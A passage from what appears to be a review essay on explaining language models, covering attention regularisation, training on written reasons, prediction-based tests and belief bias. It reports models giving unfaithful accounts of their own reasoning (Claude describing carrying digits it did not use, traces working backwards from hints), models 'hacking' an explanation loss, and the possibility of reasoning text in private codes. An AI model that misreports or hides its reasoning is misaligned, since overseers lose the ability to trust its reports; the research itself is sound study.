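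Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the random words act as noise. A model trained on few examples can memorise them instead of learning the task, and a second objective largely unrelated to the labels makes memorising harder. To check this, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could fit the training data only by memorising it. The unregularised BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and the unregularised DeBERTa after about 70. The regularised models did not converge on the training data, and their loss curves looked similar for human and random highlights.

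That shows that the extra objective hinders memorising, but not that this is why the labels improved. A comparison with ordinary remedies for memorising, such as more dropout, would have helped. Forcing attention to spread evenly did about as well as no regularisation, so not every constraint on attention helps.

### Planted punctuation

Human highlights did better than random words when the researchers planted a strong spurious correlation. They took 500 film reviews and altered 25, 50 or 75 percent of them, changing all sentence-ending punctuation to exclamation marks in positive reviews and to question marks in negative ones. They tested the models on reviews with the same planted marks, on normal reviews, and on reviews with the marks reversed.

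Every BERT model scored at least 0.99 when the marks agreed with the label. With average squared difference as the measure, the other F1 scores were:

| Altered training reviews | Trained towards | Normal reviews | Marks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Nothing | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| | Human highlights | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| | Random words | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 50% | Nothing | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| | Human highlights | 0.86 | 0.07 |
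| | Random words | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Nothing | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| | Human highlights | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| | Random words | 0.57 | 0.00 |

The jump from 0.55 to 0.83 is the best evidence in the study that human highlights help by directing the model to words like "hate" and "superb", and not only by drawing its attention away from the planted punctuation. The random words never included the planted marks, so they also drew attention away from the punctuation, but they hardly helped.

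The results in the last column are much less encouraging, because BERT got nearly all of the reviews with reversed marks wrong even with human highlights. A model that ignored punctuation would do as well on these as on normal reviews. BERT had learned to use the words when the punctuation was uninformative, but it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted. The gain on normal reviews may also simply reflect that human highlights help when there is little training data. With 75 percent of the reviews altered, only 125 normal ones were left to learn from, and human highlights had already beaten random words by 0.71 to 0.41 on 100 ordinary reviews with the same measure. Random words were also a slightly unfair comparison, since they drew attention away from the real evidence.

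With human highlights, larger values of λ improved the scores on reversed marks. DeBERTa was less affected by the punctuation from the start. With 75 percent of reviews altered and average absolute difference as the measure, it scored 0.05 on reversed marks without regularisation, 0.20 with random words and 0.37 with human highlights. Results varied a lot between runs with human highlights, and with some of the other measures, random words did as well as human highlights.

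### A better-looking explanation from the same evidence

Attention regularisation trains a model's attention weights to match human highlights, so a closer match after training doesn't show that the model relies on different words. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this with SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution from how the output changes when words are missing. They measured how often a word that people had marked ranked above one they hadn't, where 0.5 is chance. For BERT trained on the full set of short film-review snippets, using human highlights raised this score from 0.49 to 0.77 when words were ranked by attention, but the score fell from 0.64 to 0.60 when they were ranked by SHAP.

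Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found the same split and worked out how it can arise. They trained a relative of RoBERTa on the same kind of snippets, with highlights that a rule had derived from people's ratings of individual phrases. Some models got the usual loss on last-layer attention. Others had to match the highlights almost as closely as possible in a measure that combines attention across all layers. The researchers then applied DecompX, an attribution method that follows each word's contribution through the whole model and played no part in training. Agreement with the highlights is out of 100, with 50 as chance:

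| Training | Agreement, last-layer attention | Agreement, DecompX | F1, same source | F1, other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Last-layer attention loss | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Forced match across layers | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

With the usual loss, only the last layer's attention changed much. By that layer, the vector for "superb" may already contain information from words nobody marked, so the model can lower the loss by attending to it without changing the evidence it uses. Ferreira and colleagues call this hacking the loss. The small improvement on other film reviews came largely from fewer runs generalising badly, and this hacking means it can't be attributed to greater reliance on the highlighted words.

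Forcing the model to match human highlights across layers did change what it relied on, but it made the model's labels worse on every dataset in the study. This is a serious problem for the original hope, but the test was extreme. A model that closely matches a highlight can make little use of unmarked words such as "not" or "but". Weaker pressure to match might have worked better, though the study doesn't identify the right amount.

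In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a single BERT attention head to match the words people highlighted. The overlap score rose from 0.130 to 0.539, but F1 for the labels rose only from 0.674 to 0.682. On the faithfulness tests, comprehensiveness worsened slightly, from 0.447 to 0.417, while sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013.

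Models for this task are known to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of hate. After this training, the model got worse at separating hateful from harmless posts when both mentioned such a group (from 0.762 to 0.714), but it missed fewer of the hateful ones. Overall, the classifier was about as good as before, but a moderator would find its highlights much more convincing.

A model's behaviour can change even when its attributions barely change. In the punctuation experiment with 75 percent of reviews altered, human highlights greatly improved BERT's results on normal reviews, but the SHAP score moved only from 0.54 to 0.55. A review has far more words than punctuation marks, so a ranking of all of them can easily miss a change in how much a few marks matter.

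### Mixed results on other models

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested attention regularisation on four small models, BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, across 14 task versions. Average scores improved on only six to eight of them, depending on the model. The clearest success was in recognising arguments about topics absent from training, where BERT's F1 rose by 14 percent, compared with 1 percent on familiar topics. This is the pattern researchers had originally hoped for, but the other three models didn't show it, and the study had no random-word control.

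Researchers still use the approach. *Disagreeing Rationales* re-implemented the method of Eilertsen and colleagues in 2026. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which classifies the moral content of texts, trains part of the model to predict which words people would mark. The classifier blends that prediction with its own attention when it averages the word vectors. Blending the two affects the label more directly than a penalty on attention does, but each word's vector can still contain information from unmarked words.

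### Training on written reasons

People can also write out their reasons, and a model can learn to produce such explanations along with its labels. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tested this on six models with 140 to 774 million parameters. The models wrote each explanation after the label, so the explanations could help only by changing what the models learned in training.

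On natural language inference, the researchers picked out test items where giveaway words like "nobody" and "sleeping" pointed to the wrong label. With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised the accuracy of a medium-sized GPT-2 on these items from 47.6 to 51.2 percent. With 10,000 examples, they lowered the accuracy of the smaller BART model from 71.1 to 66.6 percent. In general, explanations tended to help when data were scarce and often hurt when data were plentiful. Results on common-sense questions were less consistent.

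Ross and colleagues also shuffled the explanations so that each was paired with the wrong example. For the larger BART with 1,000 examples, real explanations raised accuracy on the difficult items by 2.0 points and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5, though the uncertainty was large. On HANS, the test of the word-overlap shortcut, shuffled explanations did no worse than real ones. Overall, the content of the explanations mattered here, which is unexpected under the noise account of attention regularisation.

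Ludan, Meng and colleagues got much larger gains with GPT-3 in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (2023). The model had 175 billion parameters and wrote its explanation before its answer. They selected 1,000 training examples so that an irrelevant feature always accompanied one label. In one version, every offensive post mentioned a username and no harmless post did. The main features were sentence length, present tense, plural nouns and membership in a cluster computed from sentence vectors.

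With these cues in the training data, explanations raised average accuracy from 71.4 to 84.4 percent on inference and from 69.1 to 79.1 percent on fact-checking, but made no difference on choosing the more sensible of two sentences. Without a planted cue, they lowered accuracy on inference from 91.6 to 89.2 percent. In a test that varied the strength of one cue, explanations helped only when its correlation with the label exceeded 0.8. Few real cues are that reliable, so the method would probably help less on ordinary data.

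Explanations written by a model gave most of the benefit of human ones. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 the right answers and ten examples with human explanations, then had it write the rest. Training on these explanations improved results by 10.1 points on inference and 8.3 on fact-checking, compared with 13.1 and 10.0 for human explanations. Swapping explanations between examples with the same label still produced an average gain of 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the original explanations on the same tests. So about a quarter of the benefit didn't depend on whether the explanation was relevant to its example, and a model could supply most of the rest. GPT-3 had learned from human writing, though, so its explanations may have indirectly drawn on human reasons.

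Later tests gave broadly similar results. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Explanations written by other models improved its ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. Some kinds of random word sequence also helped, which the researchers likewise attribute to regularisation. But other models had also supplied the target ratings, so the improvement was in agreement with those models. The study also planted no spurious cues.

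*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) put mismatched explanations in the prompt, with no further training. Swapping explanations between examples of the same task sometimes lowered accuracy only slightly, while using explanations from a different task consistently lowered it.

Newer training methods have not stopped models from relying on spurious correlations. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three common ways of refining a language model after its initial training. The models often got worse as spurious correlations in the refining data became stronger. Nobody seems to have run the random-word control on models comparable to the strongest of late 2026, whose training often includes long reasoning traces.

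### When human evidence helps

Human evidence probably improves models in some conditions, but by less than the early studies suggested. Any gain that random words or shuffled explanations also produce can't be due to the human evidence. The remaining gain is largest where a strong cue competes with the real evidence, and there is no good reason to expect it elsewhere. With plenty of varied data, a model can often learn without human evidence that punctuation doesn't determine sentiment.

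Highlights can also correct a shortcut only if it relies on words people leave unmarked, such as an actor's name, so they can't correct the word-overlap rule, which uses the same words as a correct reading. A written reason could correct that rule by stating who did what to whom.

Attention can also make the training look more successful than it was. In the BERT model trained with human highlights and 75 percent altered reviews, attention ranked the highlighted words above the others 69 percent of the time, up from 49 percent without regularisation. But the model still followed the punctuation marks when they were reversed.

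## What people learn from explanations in ordinary language

Language models can explain almost any answer in fluent prose. A written explanation can state a rule or describe a series of steps, which a few highlighted words can't do, but the model may not have followed those steps to reach its answer.

### A false account of a correct sum

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) summarizes research by the AI company Anthropic into how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. It describes two paths of computation that run in parallel. One roughly estimates the sum, at about 92. The other finds the last digit, which must be 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, and together the two paths give 95.

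When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model didn't use it. The reply was right that the model gets 15 from 6 + 9, which it does using a memorised result. The researchers checked this with a text in which the same internal unit helped to complete the year 1995. When they replaced that unit with the one for 9 + 9, the model completed the year as 1998.

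The summary suggests that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, which usually mention carrying. It developed its own way of adding during training, without any such description to copy. Learning from human text can therefore make an explanation plausible without making it faithful. The false explanation would even pass an easy prediction test, because a reader who believed it would correctly predict Claude's answers to other simple sums, since both methods give the right total.

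Some ordinary explanations of Claude's answers would be accurate. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found an internal step for Texas. Replacing it with California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the model was going from the city to the state and then to its capital. A reasoning trace for the square root of 0.64 also matched what the researchers found inside the model, which included a step for the square root of 64.

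The trace for the cosine of a large number was less reliable. Sometimes it described a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. When the prompt hinted at the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. The claim that no calculation took place is weaker than the finding about addition, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, and they could have missed something.

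### Reasoning text as stored results

A reasoning trace differs from an explanation written afterwards because the model goes on to use it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that researchers should study this use instead of reading the trace as an English account of the model's reasoning. Let S₀ be the user's question and S_k the question plus the first k tokens of the trace. If M is one pass through the model, which produces one token, then

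S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ means adding the token to the end. Nothing else has to pass from one step to the next. Software usually keeps the earlier internal vectors to save time, but the model could compute them again from the text. The trace is therefore the stored state of a longer computation, and it has to contain whatever the later steps need.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. This person would write down intermediate results, leave out most of the work behind them, and perhaps use private abbreviations. Anyone else who read the board could easily misunderstand it.

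Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. After 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 comes

1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42

A program that writes out the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 needs every earlier number to find the next, but the list doesn't show the multiplication and addition used to find it. The program could instead write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, if it subtracted 10 from each number it read and added 10 to each number it wrote. It would still find the right answer, but a reader who took the written numbers literally would be wrong about all of them.

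The example shows that a text can be essential to a computation and still be incomplete or misleading to its readers, but it doesn't show that language models use private codes. Levy and colleagues accept that training on human text may push models to use words in roughly their ordinary senses, since an elaborate code would be unlike the training data and might take extra computation. Their claim that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation is too sweeping, given the trace for the square root. Their best argument is that the text has to help the model continue and, if people are to learn from it, also describe what the model is doing, and the best wording for one purpose may be bad for the other.

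### The traces that readers liked least

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps a model with what readers like. They took questions about which events overlapped in time, each with a set of facts, and trained four models with roughly one to eight billion parameters on about 3,800 of them. The training data paired each correct answer with one of four kinds of trace:

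- the original trace from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces
- a summary of that trace in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation of the answer based on that trace, also by GPT-4o-mini
- a trace that a program built by picking out the relevant facts, so that it was certain to be correct

Training on the R1 traces gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces and a set of deliberately incorrect ones were among the worst for training.

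Each kind of trace then went to 25 people, who saw five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. Nobody saw more than one kind. The paper calls the following figures medians, but values such as 3.46 look like averages:

| Question to readers | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could you follow each step? | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Was it free of major gaps? | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
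| Did it agree with the facts given? | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was it? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Readers rated the R1 traces least interpretable on every question and found them the most demanding. They gave the highest ratings to the correct traces, which had helped the models least.

The text that people find clearest isn't necessarily the best text for training a model. The study can't show which property of the R1 traces made the difference, because the four kinds of trace differ in several ways. For example, R1 traces are often very long, which gives a model more to learn from but also means more reading for people. The summaries came from the same source and readers rated them much higher, so length was probably a large part of the problem for readers.

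These ratings measure how the text felt to read. Bhambri and colleagues say the questions about gaps and agreement with the facts measure faithfulness, but a reader can answer both by comparing the trace with the passage, without knowing anything about the model. Claude's story about carrying the 1 would probably have received the top score on every question in the table.

### Scoring predictions

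Simulatability tests avoid this problem by measuring whether an explanation improves predictions of the model's other outputs. Mayne and colleagues used real records, such as medical and census data, and asked each model a yes/no question about them.

Suppose a model is given the profile of a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol. It answers that he doesn't have heart disease, giving as reasons that he is fairly young and his cholesterol is normal. A second profile is identical except that the man is over sixty. Without the explanation, an observer sees two nearly identical patients and predicts another "no", but with it, the observer notices that age mattered and predicts "yes". If the model does answer "yes", the explanation has corrected the observer's prediction.

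Over many such pairs, the gain is the net share of the observer's errors that the explanations remove. If an observer makes 30 errors without explanations, and the explanations correct 13 of those but cause 4 new ones, the gain is 9/30, or 30 percent. The gain can therefore be positive even when some explanations mislead the observer.

Mayne and colleagues scored 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets, and the profiles in each pair differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers. Explanations from the 18 tested models raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to the gains of 11 to 37 percent mentioned earlier. The gains varied even more by subject, from an average of 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas about driving to 42.8 percent on diabetes.

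No explanation could have brought the gain to 100 percent, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible gain for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. That limit was 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, whose actual gain was 34.9 percent, and 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 35.6 percent. Inconsistent answers therefore explain only a minority of the errors that remained.

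About 6 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction, with the smallest models at the top of that range. On the census data, where models had to guess who earned more than $50,000 a year, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing sex, race or age did not. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed obviously relevant facts, rather than to have been hiding prejudice of the kind suggested by the driving dilemma, where GPT-5.2 swerved once the sexes were swapped.

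### How much comes from the model's knowledge of itself

An explanation may help an observer because it contains information about the model, or because it is a sensible argument about the question. Mayne and colleagues separated these by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's |
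|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than substitutes from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was small, since the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain.

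The shared nine-tenths can still be accurate. If two models both base a diagnosis on age and blood pressure, an explanation that mentions age and blood pressure is accurate for both. But a high gain doesn't show that the explanation was based on the model's internal workings, because another model given only the question and the answer could have written an explanation nearly as useful.

### Observers that ignore the explanation

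Language models are cheap to use as observers, but they may answer the question themselves and ignore the explanation. Poché and colleagues studied this problem with text classifiers. Their observers read examples with the classifier's labels and explanations, then predicted its labels for new texts without further help.

The researchers arranged for the classifier to be wrong on half of the new texts. An observer who always gave the correct label would therefore match the classifier 50 percent of the time. Yet, as described earlier, observers without any explanation sometimes matched it more than 70 percent of the time. In those cases, even if they matched the classifier on every text it labeled correctly, they must also have matched at least 40 percent of its mistakes. Perhaps the texts it misclassified also misled other models.

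Adding explanations made little difference to the observer models' scores. The researchers tried named concepts, highlighted words and written reasons with four observers. Three improved slightly, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse. Sometimes the quality of the explanation did not matter. In a task of sorting biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another gave the class only one concept, built from words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted as evidence against it, yet both methods scored 0.712.

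Observers generally made worse predictions when explicitly told to imitate the classifier. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and observers were less able to work out the answer alone. Poché and colleagues note that these results do not prove that observers ignored the explanations.

Their result is a bigger problem for rankings of explanation methods than for Mayne and colleagues. An observer that ignores explanations will make the same predictions with and without them, which can hide a gain from explanations but can't create one. In a ranking, however, a method may score badly only because the observer didn't need its explanations. The observers in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently.

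### Which kinds of explanation help

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation on the same task. Three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. An attribution method had identified the sentences and words that most affected the first answer. The table gives the average rise in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer:

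| Explanation of the first answer | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 13.8 |
| Influential sentence plus its most influential word | 8.6 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 2.1 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 |

Single words didn't help the observer, which suggests that isolated highlights can be a poor way to convey what a model will do, even when those words affected the output. Whole sentences were much better, and quoting three instead of one raised the improvement from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Most of the benefit disappeared when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as a more readable sentence.

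The reasoning traces may have helped partly because they revealed the answer. In one example, the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine, and the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The observer at first predicted that the model would give a date. After reading in a trace that the passage doesn't mention an Eastern office, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The trace names the office in the second question, so the observer hardly had to work out anything about the model.

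Hong and Roth also gave the observer one model's trace and asked it to predict another model's answers. Traces from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the improvement would have applied to any model, as with the explanations that Mayne and colleagues swapped.

The advantage of reasoning traces may not carry over to other tasks. An earlier study by Hong and Roth, from January 2026, used yes/no questions that need several facts. Model observers gained slightly more from explanations written after the answer than from traces. These explanations raised the weaker observer's accuracy by 31.5 points, compared with 30.2 for traces, and the stronger observer's by 15.6 points, compared with 14.9.

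### When people make the predictions

The January study also tested people, in the "robot" experiment described earlier, and they gained far less. After the 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

That is a gain of about 5 percent on the scale that Mayne and colleagues use. There were seven kinds of follow-up questions, with 100 of each, so people made about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent. People's accuracy fell by 2 points on follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5 and stayed the same on those written by Llama 3.3. It rose most, by 6 points, when the follow-up question included an extra fact as background.

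The volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. The rise in confidence matters more, because people in that position may rely on a model more without understanding it better. Part of the rise may have come from seeing each question a second time, since the explanation always came second.

Volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction, and their notes suggest why only some explanations helped. They predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used the eligibility condition to predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, volunteers had no basis for a prediction. An impressive but irrelevant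 detail could also lead them to change a correct prediction. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly inferred that the model would answer that police officers are in danger.

Model observers are evidently poor substitutes for people in this test. On the questions people answered, the model observer's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, even though there were just two possible answers. The sizes of the gains also aren't fully comparable, because the model observers could apparently decline to guess. The weaker one started at 40.5 percent on one set of questions, which is below chance and suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, an explanation that only led it to guess would still have raised its score.

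No comparable human test exists for the gains that Mayne and colleagues report. People might do better on the study's medical and census profiles than on general questions, because the profiles are short and differ in only one or two features. The result shows that the explanations contain usable information, but not that people would use it.

### Readers who predict their own answer

People may do badly on these tests because they predict what they themselves would answer. A related habit is belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by prior belief instead of by logic. If no animals could fly, then no birds could fly and no cats could fly. People are more likely to reject the conclusion about birds, although both arguments are valid.

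González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether belief bias distorts evaluations of explanations. They trained one BERT model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and it got about 75 percent right. They trained another to find the last word of the question and answer with that word's first occurrence in the passage, and it got about 15 percent right.

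In total, 123 crowd workers predicted the models' answers, with 35 questions each. Some saw no explanation. Others saw ten highlighted words, chosen either by plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, or by the more elaborate method of integrated gradients. After every prediction, they saw what the model had really answered. The table leaves out their first 15 questions, which served as practice:

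| Model and highlights | Predictions that matched the model | Predictions that matched the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silly rule, none | 16% | 48% |
| Silly rule, integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Silly rule, plain gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Good model, none | 45% | 46% |
| Good model, integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Good model, plain gradients | 79% | 81% |

When the model followed the silly rule, workers who saw no highlights gave the correct answer three times as often as the model's answer. They didn't discover the rule, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. Highlights helped workers abandon their own answers, but the highlights could also contain the model's answer, so some workers may have copied it without learning how the model worked.

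Which method looked better also depended on the model. Integrated gradients scored 5 points higher on the good model, the kind usually tested, and plain gradients scored 11 points higher on the silly one. A good model mostly gives the answers people expect, so readers can score well on a test that uses only good models by knowing the subject. González and colleagues also added misleading sentences to the passages to confuse the good model. Workers who saw plain gradients then matched the correct answer 60 percent of the time and the model's answer only 49 percent of the time.

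People and model observers can both make the mistake of answering the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer. Instructions don't reliably prevent this. The crowd workers still did this even though they knew they had to match the model, and telling model observers to imitate the classifier made them worse at doing so. González and colleagues and Poché and colleagues both recommend including more of the model's mistakes in the test, which makes the problem visible.

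### Explanations that change the reader's mind

An explanation can also change what readers believe about the question itself. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, they had GPT-4o argue for and against both the correct answer and a wrong one. One question asks where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is a bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer on the grounds that bedrooms are private and quiet, and against it on the grounds that people in many households share them.

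Such arguments add no facts about the person in the question. They only point to circumstances that may or may not apply. Even so, they changed how people rated the answers on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely):

| Argument shown | Social, correct answer | Social, wrong answer | General, correct answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
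| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

People rated correct answers lower when they read arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is no more than plausible. Another possible reason is that the ratings without arguments came from different participants in an earlier study, who may have rated more generously.

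The ratings with arguments for and against an answer don't have that problem, because both come from the new study's 3,000 human judgements. Ratings were 0.6 to 1.1 points higher when people saw the argument for an answer than when they saw the argument against it. Ratings fell in between when people saw both. The difference between the two arguments is large for questions on which everybody is an expert, and people are presumably easier to sway on subjects they know less about.

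GPT-4o wrote these texts to argue for or against an answer the researchers had chosen, not to explain its own answer. But a model's explanation of its own common-sense answer looks much the same. "A bedroom is private and quiet" could be an argument for the answer or the model's stated reason for giving it, and readers cannot tell which from the words alone.

Persuasion can also raise scores on prediction tests without teaching readers anything about how the model works. Suppose a model's explanation changes a reader's answer to a question from no to yes. If the reader then predicts the model's answer to a related question by asking what is true, the prediction is more likely to be right, because the reader and the model now agree about the subject. An explanation from a different model with the same opinion could have the same effect, which may be one reason why swapped explanations did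 nearly as well in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The arguments also swayed the language models that Palta and colleagues tested.

Researchers could check for this by asking readers to answer the follow-up question themselves as well as predict the model's answer. If readers learned about the model from the explanation, their predictions should improve even where they still disagree with the model's answer.

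## The arguments for and against matching explanations to people

An explanation can change readers' minds without teaching them anything about the model. People who oppose matching explanations to human expectations mostly worry about this. Those who favour matching worry more about true explanations that readers can't use or will misunderstand.

### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to argue that machine explanations should build on how people explain things to each other. The argument rests on the assumptions that people bring their usual habits and social expectations to a machine's explanation, and that AI researchers, who mostly rely on their own intuition, are badly placed to judge what helps other people.

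People often explain an event by contrast with something that didn't happen. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was leaving it closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. People also select from an event's many causes, and rarely expect to hear more than one or two. And they treat explaining as part of a conversation, in which the explainer takes into account what the listener already believes.

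Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods, such as insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. The answer needn't mention eyes or wings. The user then points out that an octopus can have eight legs too. The number of legs doesn't explain why the label was spider instead of octopus, so the answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

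For a classifier, a feature of the input x explains why the label is P rather than Q only if it raises the ratio p(P | x) / p(Q | x). A feature that makes both labels more probable by the same factor does not explain the choice between them. Few explanations of language models make this kind of contrast. Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite a 2021 survey of more than 200 papers. About 44 percent of the papers used attribution methods, and fewer than 1 percent used counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the output.

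Miller's argument supports matching the form of human explanations more than their content. Miller notes that people are biased in how they select causes. Someone who selected causes for the film-review classifier the way people usually do might keep "great movie" and drop "Morgan Freeman" because an actor's name seems irrelevant, and readers would miss the one cause that mattered.

### Faithful explanations that mislead

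Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that an explanation can be faithful and still give readers a false picture of the model. Their main example is a classifier with two parts. A selector picks some words h from the text x, and a predictor chooses the label y from those words alone:

h = select(x), y = predict(h)

Because the predictor never receives the rest of the text, researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation.

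Suppose "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in such a classifier's training data, and the classifier labels this review negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The highlighted word is "disappointed", so the label looks like an innocent mistake. But "Iran" makes the selector pick "disappointed", which makes the predictor output "negative". The selector's training rewarded it for imitating human highlights, and people avoid giving a word like "Iran" as their reason. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive.

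Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for hidden information in the highlights of real classifiers. They trained another network to guess a classifier's label from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it was right 69.1 percent of the time for one classifier and 54.2 percent for another, where chance is 50 percent. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. Positions could also correlate with the label because of how reviews are written, for instance if critics put their verdict in a different place when they like a film.

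"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution" proposes a stricter standard, aligned faithfulness. The explanation must accurately describe what caused the output, and the model must behave the way people assume it does when they see the explanation. Readers of a highlight may assume that the model summarised the text and then judged the summary, or that it judged the whole text and then picked out evidence, but a classifier with a selector that picks the highlight isn't guaranteed to do either.

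Jacovi and Goldberg change the order of the steps so that readers can safely assume the highlighted words are evidence for the label, but not that they are all of the evidence. The predictor first labels the full text, the selector then looks for words that support the label, and a check confirms that those words alone produce the same label. If "disappointed" alone produces a negative label, it passes the check, even if "Iran" also influenced the label. The method is therefore aligned only for readers who assume no more than it guarantees, and someone has to ask readers what they assume to find out whether that holds.

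### Reading a program as if it were a person

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) examines the everyday concepts people use to make sense of behaviour. Its example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris covers the car's camera, so the software registers a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and the car drives at 50. A bump that nobody could have seen then throws it off the road.

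People divide such a story into how the software represented the world (a limit of 50), what caused that representation (the sign and the debris), and what else affected the outcome (the bump). If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people may guess it wrongly. For example, they may conclude that the software can't read signs if they aren't told about the debris, or expect any car doing 50 to crash there if they aren't told about the bump. Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide variety of explanation methods and found that each left something out.

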